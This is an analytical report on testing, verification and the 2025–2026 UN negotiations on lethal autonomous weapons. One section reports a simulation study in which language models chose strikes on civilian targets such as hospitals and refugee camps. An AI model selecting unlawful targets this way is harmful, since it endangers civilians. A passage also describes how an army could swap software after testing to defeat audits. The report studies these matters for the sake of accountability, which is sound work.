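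*Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (Nardacci, 2026) suggests measuring a system that identifies surrendering people by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of surrendering people whom the system recognises. Precision is the share of people it marks as surrendering who really are. If the system meets 1,000 people, 50 of whom are surrendering, it might recognise 48 of those 50 but also mark 95 fighters as surrendering. Its recall would be 96%, but its precision only about 34%.

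The legal problem is that the vehicle would shoot two people who are surrendering. The army will also worry about the 95 fighters it would spare, some of whom will shoot back. Engineers can reduce one kind of error by changing how sure the software must be before it fires, but this increases the other kind. For example, a vehicle that never fires has perfect recall but spares every fighter. A standard therefore has to set a minimum recall, which no treaty does, or developers will be tempted to improve precision by letting the vehicle shoot more people who surrender.

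Nardacci, the founder of the Human Flag Association, argues in the working paper that leaving out an achievable safeguard may need a legal justification, but does not claim that the law requires any particular device. A safeguard might count as achievable if a prototype has worked in realistic surroundings, suitable training data exist, and the system can respond before the weapon fires. This framing is sensible, but the paper contains no test results, so it does not show that any existing system meets these conditions.

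The software that recognizes surrender could not be entirely secret, because soldiers need to know which gestures will stop the gun. An enemy who knows those gestures can fake them. The law of war prohibits feigning surrender in order to attack, but the prohibition will not always prevent it.

The other option is to keep the weapon away from people. Buchan gives a comparable example of an autonomous incendiary weapon that reviewers approve only for use against unoccupied structures and vehicles. Prohibiting the weapon from targeting people would not be enough, because a tank crew can also surrender, and software designed to detect tanks may not recognize crew members climbing out with their hands up.

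### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Testers stage 3,000 surrenders in front of the driverless vehicle, and it holds fire every time. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the vehicle's error rate is zero.

If the vehicle wrongly fires with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 trials without an error give an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000, and 300 give only 1 in 100. If the vehicle makes one error, the testers need about 4,700 trials to support the 1 in 1,000 bound.

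The bound means that a vehicle with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass such a test at most 5% of the time, not that a vehicle that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

Only surrenders count towards the 3,000. If testers run 3,000 ordinary encounters and one person in 20 surrenders, they have 150 relevant trials and a bound of 2%. The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 images come from 30 videos of the same few actors, the number of independent trials may be closer to 30, which gives a bound of about 10%.

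The result also applies only to the conditions of the test. Three kinds of light, four kinds of weather and five ways of surrendering make 60 combinations. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of them, testers would need 180,000 trials without an error. They could run most of these in simulation, but the result would then depend on how closely the simulated soldiers resemble real ones. Testers would also have to repeat the trials after any update that might affect recognition.

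Test results are even less reliable against an enemy, who will look for conditions in which the weapon fails. Buchan mentions that someone could alter a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport. Buchan also warns that when developers can't explain why a system passes its tests, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". Reviewers might restrict such a system to defence, to stable surroundings, or to use under direct human control.

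These limits are a reason to require testers to state a numerical bound and list their test conditions, so that a commander knows what they have and have not shown. The US directive does not quantify "sufficient confidence", and negotiators in Geneva have deleted a clause on reliability from their draft.

The tests measure whether the vehicle classifies people correctly, so even a very low error rate would not show that anyone had judged an attack. Whether firing at four soldiers beside a crowded bus stop would be excessive depends on what the commander hopes to achieve, which is not in the test data. High accuracy may even worsen officers' automation bias.

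Militaries could also test the officers who review targets. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A military could add false targets to an officer's queue, such as a former barracks with a new wall and a playground, and have the system remove them before they reached a pilot. If officers rejected all 300 planted targets, the upper bound on the share they miss would be about 1%. This result would show that they were paying attention, which a record of approvals cannot show, but not whether they weigh civilian deaths well.

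### Would a language model bomb a hospital?

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how three large language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1) choose targets. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an air conflict for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds hit military targets, five hit "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five hit civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

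| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

The region made little difference to how often the models struck civilian targets. Among the models, the clearest difference was between Llama and Gemini, while the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the deaths expected from a strike on each type of dual-use and civilian target. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the early turns of the conflicts to 27.7 in the late ones.

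The violations were a small share of all choices. Six countries taking three actions over 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation, and Llama chose a civilian target in about 1.4% of them and Gemini in about 0.4%. Picking at random from the list would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per simulation. But a law-abiding planner should have chosen no civilian targets, because the menu clearly labelled them and the models did not have to make difficult identifications.

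Drinkall acknowledges that the study has no human baseline and may have encouraged aggression because half the actions on its list are strikes. The study also tests only whether a model will choose a target identified as civilian. In Minab, the file may have described a school as part of a naval base, which would be a different danger.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and by December 2026 OpenAI and Google had released several newer generations. Drinkall did not test Claude or any model adapted for military use. The rates are therefore weak evidence about what armies use now. The method is more useful, because a ministry or an outside laboratory could repeat it with each new release. They would need many more runs, since even 30 simulations with no civilian strike would leave an upper bound of about 10% on the share that include one.

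### Who could check from outside

Several existing or proposed schemes could involve someone other than the ministry that wants the weapon.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) to deal with weapons that change after their review. Every AI system would have a registry entry naming a legally responsible person or organisation. A defence ministry would link its weapons review to the exact version of the model that the lawyers examined. Periodic checks would compare the fielded system with the registered one, and a system could lose its permission to act after an unauthorised learning update.

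AULA would also turn orders into machine-readable rules. A "legal interlock", on a separate chip in physical systems, would check each action against those rules before the system could act. In the paper's fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone loses its radio link in the mountains. The chip still blocks manoeuvres outside the mission plan, the mission's authority expires at preset limits, and the drone sends back its records when the link returns. For weapons, the records would include what each officer approved and on the basis of which data.

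This would work best for rules that a chip can check easily, such as limits on area or time. To enforce a rule against shooting people who surrender, the interlock would have to recognise surrender, so it would need the same software and the same 3,000 trials. The registry would also show only that a weapon had changed, not whether the original approval was sound. In the plan for coalitions, each state has its own registry, so foreign investigators would still depend on that state for access. AULA is a proposal that has not been empirically validated, and the authors leave its application to lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

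One advantage of engineering standards is that no single army writes them. In 2024 a research group at the standards arm of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, published a framework for human decision-making in autonomous defence systems, from the first design choices to retirement. This scope is useful because the people who choose the training data and set the confidence threshold make part of the judgment that the law requires of a commander. But the framework is voluntary, and the IEEE does not check whether armies follow it. A treaty or procurement law could make it the basis of a real check by requiring compliance and naming an auditor.

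NATO has come closer to certification. In February 2023 its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, planned for completion by the end of that year. The standard was meant to turn the alliance's principles, such as reliability and traceability, into concrete checks for companies and institutions. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 still listed an alliance-wide system for testing and evaluation among its goals. A NATO certificate could prevent a member from lowering its standards without the others noticing. Countries outside the alliance would have less reason to trust it, since the certifiers would represent the armies that use the weapons.

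Arms control treaties allow the most intrusive checks, because they let a rival's inspectors in. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. This worked because a missile is large and hard to duplicate. Software is harder to inspect this way because an army can copy it in seconds. Counting drones would also reveal little about how an army uses them, because the same drone can wait for an operator's approval in one mode and attack by itself in another.

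The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "managed access", which lets a state protect sensitive information during an inspection by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. This is a reasonable compromise for chemical weapons because inspectors can still take samples. It would work less well for autonomous weapons, because most of the evidence is on the computers that the state may log off.

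An outside laboratory could test a driverless vehicle's software without reading the code. It could run a sealed copy in a real vehicle and publish the number of trials, the conditions and the errors, perhaps leaving out the conditions that would help an enemy most. It would also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. After a suspected unlawful killing, investigators could compare that fingerprint with the one from the vehicle involved to check whether it was running the software the laboratory tested.

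A match would prove that the files are the same, but not that the vehicle was running that file when it fired. The army could load different software after the test and restore the approved version before the investigators arrived. A tamper-resistant chip that logged every change would make this harder, if the investigators trusted whoever built the chip. A loitering munition usually destroys its chip when it hits the target, so it would have to transmit its records before impact, which jamming could prevent.

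## The draft text negotiated in Geneva

No treaty sets an error rate for autonomous weapons or names anyone to inspect them. In September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement, which is the closest that states have come to a common standard. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed, according to the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The elements are not binding, but the United States, Russia and China all accepted them, and the successive drafts show what had to change before those three countries agreed.

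### From principles to a rolling text

In 2019 the Group agreed on eleven guiding principles. The best known is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Others confirm that humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons and that armies should operate them within a responsible chain of command. The principles do not specify exactly what a person has to do. Humans and machines may interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life, so a state could comply by having an officer approve each target or by having engineers restrict the software years earlier.

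In 2023 the parties to the CCW told the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The instrument could be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so states that opposed a treaty could still take part.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, combined states' proposals into a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists six full or partial versions between November 2024 and September 2025. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists two more, followed by draft reports of 7 July and 3 September 2026 and the final report. The Group worked on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was, so a state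 could withdraw support for one clause because of another.

### What a commander would have to do

The 18 December *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) shows how the elements would work. Suppose a commander wants to send a loitering munition over a town to look for rocket launchers.

The munition falls within the definition, which covers weapons that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator taking part in those steps. The munition is covered even if the commander programmed it to look for launchers and plans to hit only empty ones.

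Software that lists targets for an officer to approve falls outside the definition. A July 2024 version would also have covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", wording that the December text does not include. The campaign group Article 36 (2024) welcomed this wording as protection against loopholes. It would have covered a drone with a token "approve" button, but probably not Lavender, which is not part of a weapon.

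The commander may not use the munition if it is inherently indiscriminate, or if she cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. If it is snowing and nobody knows how the munition behaves in snow, she may not use it. These prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the text of 8 November 2024 went further and would have banned the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025 the ban had become a statement that such judgment and control "is needed". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the new wording no longer made clear that weapons without it should be illegal.

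The December text then lists measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgment and control. For the commander, they would mean:

- working within a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes
- making sure that the munition cannot significantly change its own mission, for example by learning in flight
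- having a way to deactivate it in time, "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys or neutralises itself

None of these measures sets a numerical limit, so a six-hour search of the whole town could comply, as it could under the US directive. The "and/or" also weakens the last measure. The radar-hunting drone would comply if it had a self-destruct timer, even though nobody could recall it after headquarters cancelled the raid at 11:20.

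The commander's government also has duties. It should review the munition's legality before use and again after any change that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets. It should test the munition in realistic simulations, train the people who use it, and take measures against automation bias. If a strike goes wrong, the commander and the state remain responsible, and the state must have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, which means that it investigates itself. States may voluntarily exchange information about how they review weapons.

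### Judgment joined to control

The key phrase changed several times, and each change affected how much a person would have to do.

| When | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| July 2024 | "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" |
| November 2024 | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" |
| Spring 2025 to July 2026 | "human judgement and control", with "context-appropriate" in the rolling texts |
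| Final session, September 2026 | "control and human judgement" |

"Involvement" was the weakest of these words, since a person who switches on a weapon is involved in what it does. In a United Nations transcript of an earlier session, one delegation preferred "human involvement", as Britain did, but said it could accept "control and judgment". The combined phrase gave something both to the states that had wanted meaningful human control since the debate began and to the United States, which considers judgment and control different things.

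"Context-appropriate" made the combination easier to accept because it left open when a person must act. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces questions the Chair sent to delegations after the March 2025 session. One was whether the phrase meant that people could sometimes exercise judgment and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. The ICRC would say yes, if the limits are tight enough, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would mostly say no.

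In December 2025, the Chair also moved the phrase linking human control to compliance with the law from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Article 36 had told delegations in a briefing note that this link was central to the whole text (Article 36, 2025). The move made it easier for a state to argue that human control was a new idea rather than something the law already required.

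During the final session, the Chair proposed putting "control" first, so that "human" modified only "judgment". A machine-made transcript (United Nations, 2026) records the debate. Israel supported the change because the old order "strongly invites" the reading that continuous human control is required. It said people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. Britain argued that human control is only one part of a broader set of controls, and that the important thing is to keep human judgment in applying the law. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to modify both words. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one if the rest of the paragraph kept people in charge.

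Under the new order, a boundary programmed into the munition's navigation can count as control, and the commander supplies the judgment by choosing that boundary. This is less of a defeat for the ICRC than it might seem, because its delegate told the same meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. The commander who kept the village out of her drone's search area would have met that requirement.

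The change matters more to anyone who thinks a person must be able to intervene after launch. Ireland had proposed that people keep the ability to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore answered that nobody could do this in air defence, where the threat arrives within seconds. That objection is strong for a ship under missile attack but weak for a munition that circles a town for hours. The Group could have written different rules for the two situations, as Amoroso and Tamburrini do, but it looked for one sentence to cover both.

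Türkiye later put on record that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control.

### The last two days

According to a second United Nations (2026) transcript, the Chair presented a revised draft to the Group on Thursday 3 September. He had already removed a clause against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations objected to the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the Chair feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Brazil said that further dilution "would be untenable". Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum for moving forward and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package.

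The Group diluted the text further the next day. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each of the two delegations included about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. One of the newspaper's sources called the process "a death of a thousand cuts", according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026).

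The official date of adoption is 4 September, as given in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Chair "stopped the clock" that evening, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September.

The Post based its report on three anonymous sources and documents it had reviewed. The report identified three deletions, and the earlier drafts help show what each one removed.

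| Deleted, according to the Post | Related wording in a draft | Question it helped to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Effects that are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" | Which technical safeguard? |
| Ethical considerations | "due regard for ethical considerations" | Which ethical reason? |
| Human review of targets that AI has identified | "assessment of legal obligations by a human" | Which legal rule? |

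The requirement for predictable and reliable operation was dropped from the text twice. It was in an early rolling text but not in the December 2025 version, and Human Rights Watch asked for its return. It was back by July 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft as requiring a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. On 3 September the Chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard "predictable" and "reliable" as agreed terms in humanitarian law, but he kept them and added an explanation. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that none of the four properties is in the final report.

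The final report still requires, in the Chair's summary, that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement is weaker than a reliability clause. A commander may understand that her munition confuses a lorry with a launcher one time in twenty, but a reliability clause would have obliged her government to ask whether that error rate was good enough. The clause had no number, so each government would have chosen its own, much as the Pentagon does with "sufficient confidence". The loss of "traceable" also affects outside checks, because an investigator needs a record of why the munition chose its target.

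Human Rights Watch confirms that the phrase "ethical considerations" was also deleted. The phrase was a weak answer to the ethical question, because a government could have read it as referring to civilian deaths, accountability, dignity or nothing in particular. But including it meant recognising that a lawful strike can still be wrong, as Orwell felt about shooting the man who was holding up his trousers. The principles of humanity remain in the CCW itself, whose preamble contains the Martens Clause.

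The evidence that the final report dropped human review of targets is weaker, since Human Rights Watch does not include it in its list of what the report lost. The related clause in the December text required a human to assess legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions", but it did not require anyone to look at each target before the attack. A weapon that needed a person's approval for every target would hardly be operating autonomously. A commander could probably have complied by assessing the location, timing and munition before launch.

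The Post's description makes the clause sound stricter than it was, unless a later draft had stronger wording. The clause would not have covered Maven's list of targets in Iran. Still, it was the closest to the ICRC's view that people must make the legal assessment themselves, and many states valued it. The Chair seems to have had this clause in mind on 3 September when he split a measure in two and kept the second half as "an essential measure for many".

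### Changes the Post did not list

Human Rights Watch found that the final report also dropped references to design and development. The December text had required states to take its rules into account while designing and developing autonomous weapons. This mattered because engineers determine much of what a commander can later do. For example, a commander cannot add a link for recalling the weapon on the day of the attack if the engineers left it out.

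Human Rights Watch also says that the report narrowed the relevant law from all international law to humanitarian law alone. That may slightly overstate the change. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair described a requirement a few days later to comply with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The phrase resembles an American proposal that, in Britain's view, matched the Convention's preamble and covered all the relevant obligations. Israel had objected to any wording that might bring in duties from other areas of law, while Bangladesh wanted to keep human rights and international criminal law in view. A lawyer could still argue that some human rights duties apply in armed conflict, but the phrase does not cover the armed robot at the embassy gate in peacetime.

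The definition changed as well. Before the closed meeting on 4 September, the Chair read out the Group's understanding of it, and the United Nations published a transcript. The definition covers a weapon if it "is capable of" working autonomously, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. The Group had considered but not adopted definitions based on purpose. Anduril's Altius drone would therefore be covered even if an operator approved every attack. This definition is much broader than China's, which lists five traits.

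It has an exception for weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". The Chair explained that this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. It does not include a whole class of targets from which the weapon chooses. The exception closely resembles the American category of semi-autonomous weapons, and it is just as unclear once the formation scatters.

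The duty to conduct legal reviews, at least, may have become firmer. In the December text, states "should" conduct these reviews, whereas Türkiye's statement in the same transcript lists them among the clauses that use "must". But Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted "must" only within the limits of its existing obligations. It also insisted that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. Under that reading, an outside laboratory would get no access to a munition's software.

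### The reasons on each side

There is no public record of what the US and Russian diplomats said about each clause, because the cameras were off and neither the US State Department nor the Russian foreign ministry answered the Post's questions. Russia explained its general position at the preparatory meeting for the November Review Conference. According to the UN's transcript, its delegate said that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons have big advantages for compliance with humanitarian law. He agreed that human control is important, but said its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide".

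This position is consistent with all three deletions, because each deleted clause would have given other states a standard for criticising Russia's choices. It is harder to reconcile with Russia's claim about the advantages of autonomous weapons. If these weapons reduce harm to civilians, Russia should have little reason to oppose a requirement that they work reliably.

The United States had already said in its 2018 paper that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. That view might explain why it opposed a fixed rule on reviewing targets, but not why it opposed a rule on reliability. The Pentagon's own AI principles, which Directive 3000.09 incorporates, require systems to be reliable and traceable, and Yu notes that the Post found provisions in the directive similar to the deleted ones. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Post that when the United States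 wants to preserve its military superiority, it "pushes for voluntary guidelines instead of legally binding rules".

A government lawyer could give a more respectable reason, which is that terms such as "explainable" have no settled meaning in the law of war. If they entered a treaty, an enemy could accuse an army of breaking the law for using an accurate image recogniser whose individual decisions nobody can explain. The Chair's remarks on 3 September suggest that some delegations had a similar worry. But the usual remedy for an undefined term is to define it, and the Chair had begun to do so a day before the clause disappeared.

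States that wanted stronger clauses had answered this kind of objection earlier in the week. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" made essential safeguards optional. The ICRC replied to calls for flexibility that the measures were already flexible, since they set no maximum area or time. It said they reflected what armies do with existing weapons, and warned that diluting them further would make them meaningless. Canada disagreed, and did not consider the measures existing obligations or a list that every state had to follow in full.

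After the session, Austria complained that a few delegations had made "fundamental changes" at the last minute to a text the Group had worked on for three years. It had joined the consensus anyway, and wanted the elements to become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Türkiye also joined the consensus, while restating its position that the Group's work should not be a step towards any binding instrument.

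## The 2026 Review Conference and the other routes to a standard

The elements that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted in September 2026 are not binding, and the Group's mandate expired at the end of the year. The next step was up to the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The CCW's 128 parties hold a review conference about every five years. The conference can start negotiations on a new protocol, but only by consensus, so a single state could block them.

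### 163 votes for "an instrument"

On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, urged the CCW's members to begin negotiating "an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference's final document and working papers.

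The vote shows how few states openly opposed negotiations, but it does not measure support for a treaty. "An instrument" could be a voluntary code, so a government could vote yes without wanting new law. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, kept stricter counts. In August it counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Halfway through the conference, it published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so some may be undecided.

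Governments that wanted a treaty had two draft mandates to choose from. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had submitted one by mid-October. Løvold (2026) notes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that it listed no specific bans but required negotiators to build on the September elements. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, circulated the other draft on 23 October, which allowed an extra year. The United States proposed a third mandate on 4 November, for an instrument without legal force.

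| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meeting days up to the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 30 |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 30 |

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Procedural problems held up the conference before it reached any of these proposals. Løvold (2026) wrote in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. The dispute over observers disrupted the opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By the end of the week, states had still not adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They also failed to agree on the opening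 part of a final declaration and could not formally review how the existing protocols were working.

Schialer's proposal had majority support early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal's main words changed in private.

| When | What the Group would do |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
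| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Produce a "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumably a protocol; then one without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
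| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second objection is odd, because the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

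Løvold wants a treaty, and Lex International, the group that publishes his newsletter, is not neutral either. Much of the quoted comment on the conference also comes from campaigners. But other sources confirm the final wording. The final document does not contain the word "negotiate". The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and that states had settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The accounts of the intermediate drafts and the corridor talk about Moscow come mainly from Løvold.

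Accounts differ on which countries were responsible for the failure. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) attributes it to Russia. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) reproduces a Swiss report that names the United States among the opponents of a treaty mandate. Løvold blames both countries. The final document does not name any country as responsible. Russia seems to have held out longest over the wording, while the United States had openly argued for a non-binding result since before the conference.

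The change of verb probably matters less than the change of noun. A committee told to "elaborate" a text can produce binding law. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while the Group does not know whether it is writing a protocol or a set of guidelines.

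The majority gave way because it had more to lose. Without a new mandate, the Group would have stopped meeting, which would have suited a state that sees no need for new rules. A government that wants a treaty could also have blocked the weak text, but no state did. In October Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not aim for a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

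Supporters of strict rules have used their veto before. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China were all willing to accept a CCW protocol on cluster munitions that was weaker than the treaty other states had already concluded. About 50 governments opposed it because it would have legitimised weapons they had banned, and the conference dropped it. They could block the protocol without losing the stricter rules because they already had their own treaty.

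### What the Group must do by 2028

Under the final document, the Group must draft an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The Group must consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. Its report to the CCW's annual meeting in 2028 must include a recommendation on the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

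The mandate commits states to a process but does not oblige them to adopt what the Group writes, ban any weapon or accept any new rule. The conference endorsed the September elements, so the Group has something to build on, but the ICRC pointed out in a working paper that those elements mostly confirm general principles. They omit both bans the ICRC proposed, on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, even though the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support.

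According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the Group's previous mandate was only to list the elements of a document. The Group has therefore moved from listing elements to writing the document, but the question of its legal force remains where it was in 2023. The Group will have 20 meeting days in all, less time than under any of the three proposals.

The 2028 deadline may slip. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, says the Group's 2023 mandate was to finish preferably before the end of 2025. The Group finished in September 2026. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but ThePrint reported that Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Group, acknowledged in March that states would miss that target.

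If everything goes well, states could adopt a protocol in late 2028. The CCW's two most recent protocols, on blinding lasers and on explosive remnants of war, each took nearly three years to enter into force. At that pace, the new protocol would enter into force in 2031, and it would bind only the states that had ratified it. The laser protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, more than 30 years after its adoption.

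### Progress or delay

In a statement quoted in Ticinonews' *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward and argued that it showed progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions. All the main military powers had agreed that an instrument was needed. The ministry acknowledged that most states had wanted a mandate for a binding instrument and that the main work was still to come.

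Switzerland had an interest in presenting the conference as a success because its own ambassador presided. However, it had wanted a different result. In a 2025 statement, it supported launching negotiations once the Group finished its work.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules, but was somewhat encouraged by the number of governments that had spoken in favour of negotiations. Stop Killer Robots was harsher, saying the "watered-down" mandate does not set out a clear path to a treaty. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned that a failure to act decisively would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Afterwards, Verity Coyle of the same organisation called the outcome disappointing because the technology was "racing ahead".

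Switzerland and the critics mostly agree about what happened, but they judge the mandate against different alternatives. Switzerland compares it with a collapse of the talks, which was a real possibility at a conference that could not adopt its own agenda, while the critics compare it with the treaty that most states wanted. The Swiss view will look better if the Group restores some of the clauses it lost in September, such as the one on reliability. The mandate does not make that easier, because the states that opposed those clauses can oppose them again.

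### The American and Russian case against a treaty

The United States argued in its working paper that states could revise a non-binding instrument more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

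The point about revision is partly right. States adopted the CCW's original rules on landmines in 1980 and did not strengthen them until 1996, so a rule that named a type of neural network would be out of date long before anyone could amend it. But the ICRC's proposed limits concern targets, time, area and the presence of civilians. A limit such as three minutes over a railway yard would make as much sense for a munition built in 2040 as for one built today.

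The argument that guidelines would be faster than a treaty is weaker. The United States proposed to take until the end of 2029 to write a first version of its guidelines, with a report to the next review conference in 2031. The seven states wanted a draft treaty in 2027. If that treaty had taken three years to enter into force, it would have done so in 2030, only about a year after the first version of the guidelines.

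Russia relied more on existing law. According to Jurist, it contended that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, raised procedural objections, and cited a 2024 paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Hardly anyone denies that existing law applies. The ICRC and lawyers such as Sari disagree about what it requires when a machine picks the target, and a government does not resolve that disagreement by saying only that the law applies. A treaty would force states to choose an interpretation. That may be the real objection, since states that prefer to interpret the law case by case would lose freedom even under a treaty that only clarified it.

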